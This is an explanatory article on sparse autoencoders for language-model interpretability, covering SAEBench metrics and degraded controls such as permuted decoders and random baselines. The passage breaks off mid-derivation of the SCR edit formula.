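# Using degraded controls to validate sparse autoencoders, and the limits of encoder-only benchmarks

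## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is it scored?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units, and then rebuilds the original state from that list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train sparse autoencoders in the hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise, such as French text or the name of a city. Benchmarks score how well an autoencoder does this. Researchers can test a benchmark by using it to score a degraded control, which is an autoencoder they have damaged on purpose, for instance by shuffling some of its weights. If it scores the same as the undamaged version, the benchmark does not measure whatever the damage destroyed.

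### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector of numbers, called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model used in much of this research, the vector passed from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 2,304 entries. Later layers work only from these vectors, so the vectors must contain whatever the model has inferred about the text by that point.

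It is hard to interpret a model by examining single neurons, the units that each supply one entry of an activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, one early attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 automatically used GPT-4 to write short explanations, which captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2 percent.

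One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and tested on miniature networks. It assumes that a model represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. An activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap when there are more features than dimensions (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). This overlap causes interference, which means that one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

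*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows why this can still work with an example that stores three colours in two dimensions. The directions for red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each colour's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that colour's direction. Red alone, at strength 1, gives a reading of 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero recovers red exactly. Red and green together give readings of only ½ each, and all three at equal strength cancel to the zero vector, so the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that the colours seldom occur together.

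Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, despite the interference between them. The researchers stressed that it is uncertain how far this carries over to real language models. Some features also seem to have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

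Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a toy model that has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. They decomposed the activations of a trained model instead.

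### Encoder, decoder and training loss

The tool for taking activations apart comes from sparse coding and dictionary learning, fields whose work Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace back to the 1990s. An activation vector x with d entries goes in, and the encoder turns it into a longer vector z with d_sae entries:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of z is a latent. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of x with one row of the matrix W_enc, adds an offset from b_enc, and applies the activation function σ, which sets most entries to zero. The decoder then maps z back:

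x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each weighted by how strongly its latent fires, plus a constant. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines which direction it adds to the reconstruction. The pairing is the correspondence between when a latent fires and the direction it adds.

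In the colour example, an autoencoder with three latents could use the three colour directions both as rows of W_enc and as columns of W_dec, with no offsets and with σ setting negative values to zero. A pure red input gives z = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns red. The equations don't require the rows and columns to match, because W_enc and W_dec are separate matrices, but developers often start training with them matched. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, both start with one matrix as the transpose of the other and then let them diverge during training. They found that this helps prevent dead latents, which never fire.

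Real autoencoders have far more latents than the activation vector has entries. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one on GPT-4 with 16 million.

Training needs no labels. The developer runs the language model over a large body of text, collects activation vectors, and adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss

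L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z, and the constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful. The developer also holds the decoder columns at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match. The loss does not depend on what the language model later does with the activations.

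Two numbers summarise the outcome. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per input; Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the range that researchers usually study. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation vector and the sums run over many inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always guessing the mean. The two numbers trade off because using more latents makes reconstruction easier.

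Most competing architectures change σ or the penalty. ReLU, the original choice, sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for further sparsity. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the others, so the developer can set L0 directly and drop the penalty. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) applies the same limit across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. JumpReLU (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, *Jumping Ahead*, 2024) sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. It penalises L0 itself, which avoids shrinking the values of active latents as an L1 penalty does. Matryoshka autoencoders, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train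 each dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own.

### Scoring without an answer key

The central difficulty in judging a sparse autoencoder is that researchers do not know which features the language model represents, so they cannot compare the latents with those features directly. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity that they could use as test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, but reported that they had found nothing satisfactory.

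Reconstruction and sparsity are the obvious metrics because training already optimises them, but good scores on both can be uninformative. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. Karvonen and colleagues describe a milder problem that occurs in practice, called feature absorption. A latent for words that begin with S might fire on 95 percent of such words and skip an arbitrary 5 percent, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Leaving the general latent off makes the code sparser but harder to interpret.

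A further core score, loss recovered, puts x̂ in place of x inside the language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_0) / (H_orig − H_0)

H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H_0 is its loss when zeros replace them. Zeros raise the loss so much that a high fraction is easy to reach. The 16-million-latent autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

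Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are tasks that a good autoencoder should do well on if its latents match real features. SAEBench is a suite of eight such measures, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 autoencoders. They advise against combining the results into one number, because the measures have different scales and noise levels and users have different needs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the suite the de facto standard and selects six of its evaluations as measures of general quality, including one added after the suite was published. He leaves out the absorption test, which diagnoses a single failure, and a test of deleting dangerous knowledge, which needs chat models.

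### The six evaluations, step by step

Sparse probing tests whether a handful of latents is enough to recognise a concept that people have labelled in advance. A probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that predicts a label from a vector. Suppose the task is to tell French text from text in other languages:

1. The evaluator runs the texts, cut to 128 tokens, through the language model and encodes the activations into latents.
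2. For each text, the evaluator averages every latent over the tokens.
3. The evaluator ranks the latents by how much their averages differ between French and other texts, and keeps the top k, where k is 1, 2 or 5.
4. The evaluator trains a probe on those k numbers, using 4,000 texts, and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new ones.

With k = 1, a high score means that a single latent is nearly a detector of French. The full evaluation has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.

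The sae-probes variant measures the same thing with more data and a more carefully tuned probe. It follows work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues and has 113 tasks from 113 datasets, while the original has 35 tasks from five. Training adds an L1 penalty on the probe's own weights, and cross-validation sets the strength of that penalty. For a task like the French one, the evaluator would set aside part of the training texts, fit the probe on the rest at several strengths, see which strength best predicts the held-back part, and repeat this with other parts held back. The evaluator would then score the probe on the test texts. The original version uses the same fixed probe settings for every task.

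Automated interpretation, or autointerp, measures whether a latent can be described in words well enough to predict when it fires, without using a fixed list of concepts. The evaluator samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and tests each in two phases. In the first, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives passages on which the latent fires, with the triggering tokens marked, and writes a description such as "the phrase *don't stop* or *can't stop*". Some of these passages are the latent's strongest activations, and others are sampled with a probability that rises with activation. In the second phase, a language model receives the description and 14 new passages, shuffled and unmarked. Ten are random, two are among the latent's strongest activations, and two come from the weighted sampling. The model predicts which passages make the latent fire, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions,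 averaged over latents.

The remaining three evaluations intervene on the latents and watch what changes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents can cure a classifier of a bias. It automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person picks the latents by hand. One of its tasks uses short biographies of professors and nurses:

1. The evaluator assembles a skewed training set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and trains a linear classifier on it. Gender predicts profession perfectly in this set, so the classifier comes to rely on both.
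2. The evaluator trains a separate probe to predict gender and ranks the latents by attribution, that is, by how much each contributes to that probe's output.
3. The evaluator sets the top N latents to zero, decodes, and adds back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The activation vector then differs from the original only by the missing contributions of those N latents.
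4. The biased classifier sorts a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, on the basis of the edited activations.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

SCR = (A_edited − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

A_biased and A_edited are the classifier's accuracies on the balanced set before and after the edit, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the concept of interest. If A_biased is 60 percent, A_edited is 74 percent and A_clean is 95 percent, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60), or 0.4. Karvonen and colleagues vary N from 5 to 500 and present their main results at 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the canonical setting. A second group of tasks uses product reviews, with sentiment in place of gender.

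Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data with no built-in bias, and tests whether the latents for one class can be removed without harming the classification of others. One version uses biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The evaluator trains five probes on the language model's activations, one for each profession, and finds the N latents that contribute most to each probe's positive prediction. The evaluator then zeroes the dentist latents, adds back the reconstruction error as in SCR, and records how far the accuracy of each of the five probes falls. The evaluator repeats this for the other four professions. The TPP score is the average fall in the targeted probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others'. If removing the dentist latents lowered the dentist probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and each other probe's by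 1 point, the difference for dentists would be 0.14. A score near zero can mean that the edit hardly affects any probe, or that it lowers the accuracy of all of them by similar amounts.

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, goes further and changes what the language model itself writes. Jing Huang and colleagues designed it for interpretability methods in general. The standard example is to make a model place Paris in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French:

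1. The evaluator keeps only the entities and prompts that the model handles well, 500 entities and 90 prompt templates in all. The entities are cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender.
2. The evaluator encodes the activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo" into latents.
3. A mask, which the evaluator trains on 7,000 examples, selects the latents to copy from Tokyo into Paris. Half of the examples reward a change of country and half reward leaving other attributes alone.
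4. The decoder turns the altered latents back into an activation vector. The evaluator inserts it at the last token of "Paris", this time without adding back the reconstruction error, because Karvonen and colleagues found that doing so often lowered the scores.
5. The model completes prompts about Paris.

The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, for example when the model names Japan as the country. The isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, for example when the language remains French. RAVEL's overall score, the disentanglement score, is the mean of the two. For a 65,000-latent autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, Chanin measured 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, for a disentanglement score of 0.706.

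## How is a degraded control built, and what does each kind of damage test?

A RAVEL disentanglement score of 0.706 is hard to interpret on its own. An edit that changed none of the model's answers would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, for an average of 0.5. To interpret a score, researchers need to compare it with what a bad autoencoder gets on the same test.

A degraded control supplies that comparison. If a benchmark's score depends on the property that the damage destroyed, the score has to fall. If the score changes by no more than reseed noise, a high score is no evidence that an autoencoder has the property. Reseed noise is the spread in scores when evaluators repeat a benchmark on one autoencoder with different random seeds.

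A fall in the score is harder to interpret, because most kinds of damage destroy several things at once and any of them could have caused it. A useful control therefore leaves as much as possible intact. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), for example, examines attempts to suppress personal data in a language model's output by intervening on latents. The simplest control for pushing activations along a latent's decoder direction is an equally large push in a random direction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the region where real activations lie, so the push might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to personal data. The paper therefore adds another control, which keeps the positions and size of the push but uses the direction of a different live latent from the same autoencoder. It uses 20 such replacements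 for each latent tested.

Degraded autoencoders are negative controls, which should score badly, while a positive control should score well. Chanin built a positive control, called an oracle, on SynthSAEBench-16k, a generator of artificial activation vectors that are sparse sums of 16,384 known feature directions. The oracle's decoder consists of the first 4,096 of those directions, and its encoder returns the exact strength of each of those features. An oracle can show that a score ranks a mediocre autoencoder above a perfect one, a fault that negative controls miss because the score might still fall for every damaged autoencoder. Researchers can build an oracle only on synthetic data, where they know the true features. This oracle is also perfect only for the features it covers. It has no latents for the other 12,288, which also contribute to the activation vectors, so it does not reconstruct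 its inputs exactly.

### Precedents: saliency maps and probes

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used broken models to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and computed the maps again. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change when the trained weights are lost. Plain gradient maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed almost the same. The researchers compared guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data but traces outlines that can pass for an explanation.

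They drew a general rule from this. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't affect its output. Researchers can reject a method if one of its invariances is incompatible with the task. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark whose score does not change when researchers damage the autoencoder.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had confounded the result. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. A map for a random network may well highlight it, and so does the correct map for a trained network, so the method need not be at fault when the two look similar. Yona and Greenfeld instead trained a network to detect whether someone had deleted the bottom half of the digit. Its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly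 from those for a random network. On their custom tasks, guided backpropagation passed the check as well as plain gradients did. They agreed that an explanation should depend on the model, but concluded that the check may be too weak to separate one method from another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, added that pure noise does very well on the check, because two noise maps do not resemble each other. They also noted that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, it stays irrelevant however the upper layers change, and a faithful map should still show it as irrelevant. They advised against using the check to rank methods. Both objections apply to autoencoder benchmarks. An unchanged score counts against a benchmark only if the damage should have changed it,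 and a bigger fall does not mean the benchmark is better.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) applied a related idea to probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, leaving the model unchanged and randomising the labels. In the control task, every English word gets one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a small neural-network probe reached 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe reached 97.2 and 71.2, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the linear probe's accuracy is much better evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

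*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also disputes the details of this control. It agrees that probing needs controls, but objects that a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text, has a single tag throughout the control task, making the task an exercise in memorisation that does not look much like language. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they want to exclude. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers patch it in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do using position alone. Another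 shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this shuffled control, so they must detect something besides position.

### Shuffling the decoder

The permuted decoder is the most precise of the controls for sparse autoencoders. To build one, the researcher randomly shuffles the columns of W_dec. This keeps the trained encoder and all the decoder directions, but assigns the directions to the wrong latents.

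A small example shows the effect. Take an autoencoder for two-dimensional activations with three latents, no offsets, and these decoder directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose that the encoder turns the input x = (3.6, 0.8) into the code z = (3, 0, 1). The decoder returns

3d₁ + 0d₂ + 1d₃ = (3, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

which is exactly x. Now shuffle the directions, so that latent 1 gets d₂, latent 2 gets d₃ and latent 3 gets d₁. The encoder has not changed, so z is still (3, 0, 1), but the decoder returns

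3d₂ + 0d₃ + 1d₁ = (0, 3) + (1, 0) = (1, 3)

The squared reconstruction error rises from 0 to 2.6² + 2.2² = 11.6, while the squared length of x is only 13.6. Edits also remove the wrong direction. In the trained autoencoder, setting latent 3 to zero subtracts d₃ from x and leaves (3, 0). In the shuffled one, the same edit subtracts d₁ and leaves (2.6, 0.8) after the evaluator adds back the reconstruction error, as in SCR and TPP.

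Scores therefore fall into three classes, according to what they depend on:

| The score depends on | Examples | Effect of permuting the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations only | L0, sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp | None |
| The set of decoder directions only | How closely the directions match known features | None |
| The pairing | Explained variance, loss recovered, SCR, TPP, RAVEL | The score can change |

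The claims in the first two rows have a short proof. Let P be the matrix that reorders the columns, so the permuted decoder is W_dec P.

1. The code z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) does not contain W_dec, so any score f(z) is the same for both autoencoders.
2. W_dec P has the same columns as W_dec in a different order, so any score g({d₁, …, dₘ}) is the same for both autoencoders.

The shuffle changes the reconstruction from W_dec z + b_dec to W_dec P z + b_dec. The two generally differ, so the scores in the last row can change.

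A benchmark in the first row is an encoder-only benchmark. Replacing the decoder, even with random numbers, cannot change its score beyond reseed noise. Chanin left the permuted decoder out of his sparse-probing plots for synthetic data because it would score the same as the original.

Even when the true features are known, quality metrics can miss a permuted decoder. Chanin uses two metrics on synthetic data. The mean correlation coefficient matches decoder directions one-to-one with true feature directions and averages their cosine similarities, so it depends only on the set of directions. The F1 score compares when each latent fires with when its best-matching feature is present, so it depends only on the encoder. Permuting the decoder changes neither score, although it makes the reconstructions wrong. Detecting this damage requires checking that each latent's firing and decoder direction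 belong to the same feature.

The shuffle damages the autoencoder because it reorders only one of W_enc and W_dec. Reordering the rows of W_enc, with their offsets and thresholds, in the same way as the columns of W_dec would only rename the latents. The shuffle affects nearly every latent, since a random permutation leaves an average of one item in its original place, regardless of the number of items. In an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, about one would keep its own direction.

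Related controls break the correspondence between two autoencoders. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed. Between 54 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, depending on the setting, and none of 4,608 pairs passed after the researchers shuffled the matches. The paper notes that this control leaves every autoencoder as trained, so it does not isolate any effect of decoder learning. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies the same random rotation to all of one autoencoder's vectors. The angles between them stay the same, but they no longer line up with the other autoencoder's vectors. Rotating a decoder would therefore reveal whether a score depends only on those angles, whereas permuting it keeps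 the same directions.

### Random weights and the matching of L0

A cruder control, random initialisation, replaces all the encoder and decoder weights with random numbers. It preserves only the architecture, meaning the number of latents, the activation function and the input size. It destroys the learned firing patterns, the learned directions and the pairing between them, so a fall in the score does not show which of these mattered. If the score does not fall, the benchmark has failed to distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, which should be very easy.

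Plain random initialisation also tends to change the sparsity. With random weights, no offsets and a ReLU, each latent has about an even chance of being active, so an autoencoder with 16,384 latents would have around 8,000 active on each token, compared with perhaps 125 in a trained one. This difference alone will change any score that varies with L0, and may even raise it. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) counted the latents whose estimated influence on a language model's output exceeds a fixed threshold. When they replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, the count rose 9.27-fold. They concluded that the trained encoder mainly suppresses background latents.

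The L0-matched random autoencoder removes this difference by tuning the firing threshold. The procedure is simple:

1. The researcher runs the language model on a sample of text and multiplies its activations by the random encoder matrix.
2. A latent fires only when its value exceeds a threshold, which is the same number for every latent.
3. The researcher raises or lowers the threshold until the average number of active latents equals the trained autoencoder's L0.

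For a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 124.7, Chanin tuned the threshold on 20,000 tokens and reached an L0 of 124.5. Those tokens give about 328 million latent values, and the largest 0.76 percent of them have to exceed the threshold.

The match covers only the average number of active latents. Chanin's trained autoencoder has a separate learned threshold for each latent, ranging from 2.59 to 16.76. He used a single threshold for the random version because a random encoder has no learned structure that separate thresholds could reflect. But separate thresholds can also even out how often latents fire, which a single threshold does not do. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a random encoder with a mean of 122.6 active latents, close to the trained autoencoder's 127.8, but a median of only 50, and 11 percent of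 its latents never fired on the calibration sample. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a single threshold is too low for some random latents and too high for others. This uneven firing could cause part of any fall in the score.

An L0-matched random autoencoder also retains a good deal of information about the input, because it has thousands of latents, each a thresholded dot product of the real activation vector with a fixed random vector. A probe may be able to use this information, so the autoencoder's score is better understood as the result for sparse random features of the same activations than as the result for guessing. These two results can differ greatly.

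### Training around a frozen part

The controls so far damage a finished autoencoder, or never train one. A frozen baseline fixes one part at random values and trains the rest. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, propose three versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction is a random vector that never changes. Training adjusts the encoder.
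- In the frozen encoder, the rows of W_enc stay random. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move a little. After each training step, the developer projects back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

Freezing a part has a very different effect from damaging it afterwards, because the other part can adapt. In the worked example, the shuffled decoder turned z = (3, 0, 1) into (1, 3). Suppose that a developer freezes this shuffled decoder and trains the encoder again. The encoder can learn to output (0, 1, 3) for the same input, and the decoder then returns

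0d₂ + 1d₃ + 3d₁ = (3.6, 0.8)

which is the exact input. The retrained encoder has relabelled its latents, and the damage is gone. A random frozen decoder is harder to work with than a shuffled one, because its directions are not the learned ones, but the principle is the same. The encoder learns when to use each direction, so the pairing is intact even though the directions are arbitrary.

Damaging a component after training therefore tests whether a score depends on it, while a frozen baseline tests whether a good score requires that component to be learned. If a permuted decoder scores as well as the original, the benchmark does not measure the pairing of latents with decoder directions. If a frozen decoder scores well, the benchmark may still depend heavily on the decoder, because training may have fitted the encoder to its random directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that the soft-frozen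 decoder can match a trained autoencoder even on RAVEL, where every edit passes through the decoder.

The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that an encoder paired with a random decoder learns to pick a few useful directions from a very large supply. Their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 32 directions per dimension. The idea for the soft-frozen version came from an ordinary training run in which explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of the steps, against a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. This resembled lazy training, in which a network lowers its loss through small adjustments to its random starting weights.

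The choice of random vectors also matters. Korznikov and colleagues tried directions drawn uniformly at random and directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. For each baseline they report whichever performed better, which was the covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and the uniform directions for the other two. The frozen decoder in their main results is therefore random but still contains some information about the model, since its directions tend to point where the activations vary most.

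A soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about the features without ever matching one. Let u be a latent's starting direction and v a feature direction perpendicular to it. The limit allows the latent to move to 0.8u + 0.6v, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline cannot align with features except by luck. Their conclusion holds for exact alignment but not for partial alignment. The soft-frozen decoder's high scores are therefore weaker evidence against a benchmark than those of a fully frozen decoder would be.

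### Randomising the language model

The remaining control damages the language model instead of the autoencoder. The researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which removes everything it learned, then runs ordinary text through it, trains an autoencoder on the resulting activations, and scores that autoencoder. The text, the model's architecture and the autoencoder's training procedure stay the same.

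*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for wider use of such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the large number of spots tested. The paper similarly shows that after all the weights of BERT, a language model, are randomised, a simple probe on its activations still predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders have also produced apparently interpretable latents from language models with random weights.

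The benchmark may still be sound despite such a result. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a latent in a random model may really fire on a particular word, and a description of it may be accurate. But the control does rule out the further inference that a high score shows what the language model has learned.

Milder damage narrows down where a result comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reinitialising a single block of the network, applying a random rotation to its activations, and using a checkpoint from partway through training. If a score persists when the researcher randomises every layer but keeps the trained token embeddings, the embeddings may already contain what the score measures. If the score rises steadily across checkpoints, it depends on something the language model acquires during training, though not necessarily on the features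 the autoencoder's users have in mind.

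## Which benchmarks can tell a trained sparse autoencoder from a damaged one?

Chanin ran two controls, the permuted decoder and the L0-matched random autoencoder, through all six SAEBench evaluations. The permuted decoder scored the same as the trained autoencoder on three of them and no better than random weights on the other three.

The trained autoencoder is from Gemma Scope and has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 124.7. It uses the JumpReLU activation function and takes its input from the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The suite's software package, *SAE Bench*, can score any object that has encoding and decoding functions, including a damaged autoencoder. Chanin ran every evaluation three times with different random seeds and turned off activation caching, so that the runs were independent.

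He used a reduced configuration to save computing time. Sparse probing covered only biographies, product reviews and news topics, SCR covered only biographies, and autointerp tested 200 latents instead of 1,000. He used the same configuration for all three autoencoders, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with scores from the full suite. The trained autoencoder's SCR score, for example, is 0.208 here and 0.287 at the default settings. Its sae-probes score also differs, at 0.881 here and 0.806 at the default settings, although he lists no change to that benchmark. His default-settings scores for this autoencoder were within 0.012 of those SAEBench's developers published, except for SCR with 500 latents, so his copy of the software seems to work as intended.

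The table gives the mean and spread over the three runs:

| Benchmark | Trained | Permuted decoder | L0-matched random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
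| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

The SAE with a permuted decoder keeps its trained encoder and learned decoder directions, but its scores on TPP, SCR and RAVEL are within 0.002 of those for random weights. Breaking the pairing between latents and directions therefore lowers these scores about as much as removing all the training.

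### Why three of the scores stay the same

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp are encoder-only benchmarks, so the shuffle could not have changed their scores. In sparse probing, the evaluator uses only the latents' activations to select latents and train the classifier.

The sae-probes variant follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which encodes only the last token of each text instead of averaging over all tokens. Its score doesn't depend on the decoder either, no matter how many datasets are used. With 113 datasets, there is so little noise that the scores of the trained and permuted autoencoders agree to three decimal places.

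In autointerp, both the marks on the firing tokens and the correct answers come from the encoder. This is a design choice, and other versions do use the decoder. The earlier paper that introduced SCR and TPP, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), also used a language model to judge latents. Its judge received passages together with the five tokens whose probability the latent raises most, which depend on the latent's decoder direction. With a permuted decoder, the judge might receive passages about television alongside tokens about chemistry, so a score based on that prompt could change.

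Because the equality follows from the mathematics, the first three rows mainly test the software. They show no sign that the code lets the decoder affect these scores. The 0.001 difference in sparse probing is well within reseed noise.

### Where the decoder enters SCR, TPP and RAVEL

SCR and TPP use the decoder twice, first to choose latents and then to edit the activations. The choice depends on the attribution score, which in the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues is

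attribution of latent i = (dᵢ · p)(z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻)

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, p is the probe's weight vector, and z̄ᵢ⁺ and z̄ᵢ⁻ are the latent's mean activations on texts with and without the concept. The first factor depends on the decoder and the second on the encoder. The product is large only if the latent fires more on texts with the concept and its decoder direction is one the probe responds to.

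Suppose p belongs to a gender probe. One latent fires on words such as "she". Its mean activation is 2.0 higher on biographies of women, and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with p, so its attribution is 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0. A second latent fires on legal terms, with a difference in mean activation of 0.1 and a dot product of 0.1, so its attribution is 0.01. If a shuffle swaps their directions, the attributions become 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. Neither latent now stands out as a gender latent, because the gender direction has moved from the latent that fires on words such as "she" to the one that fires on legal terms.

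In the edit itself, Karvonen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after decoding. If S is the set of latents that the evaluator zeroes, the result is

x_edited = (x̂ − Σ zᵢdᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over i in S

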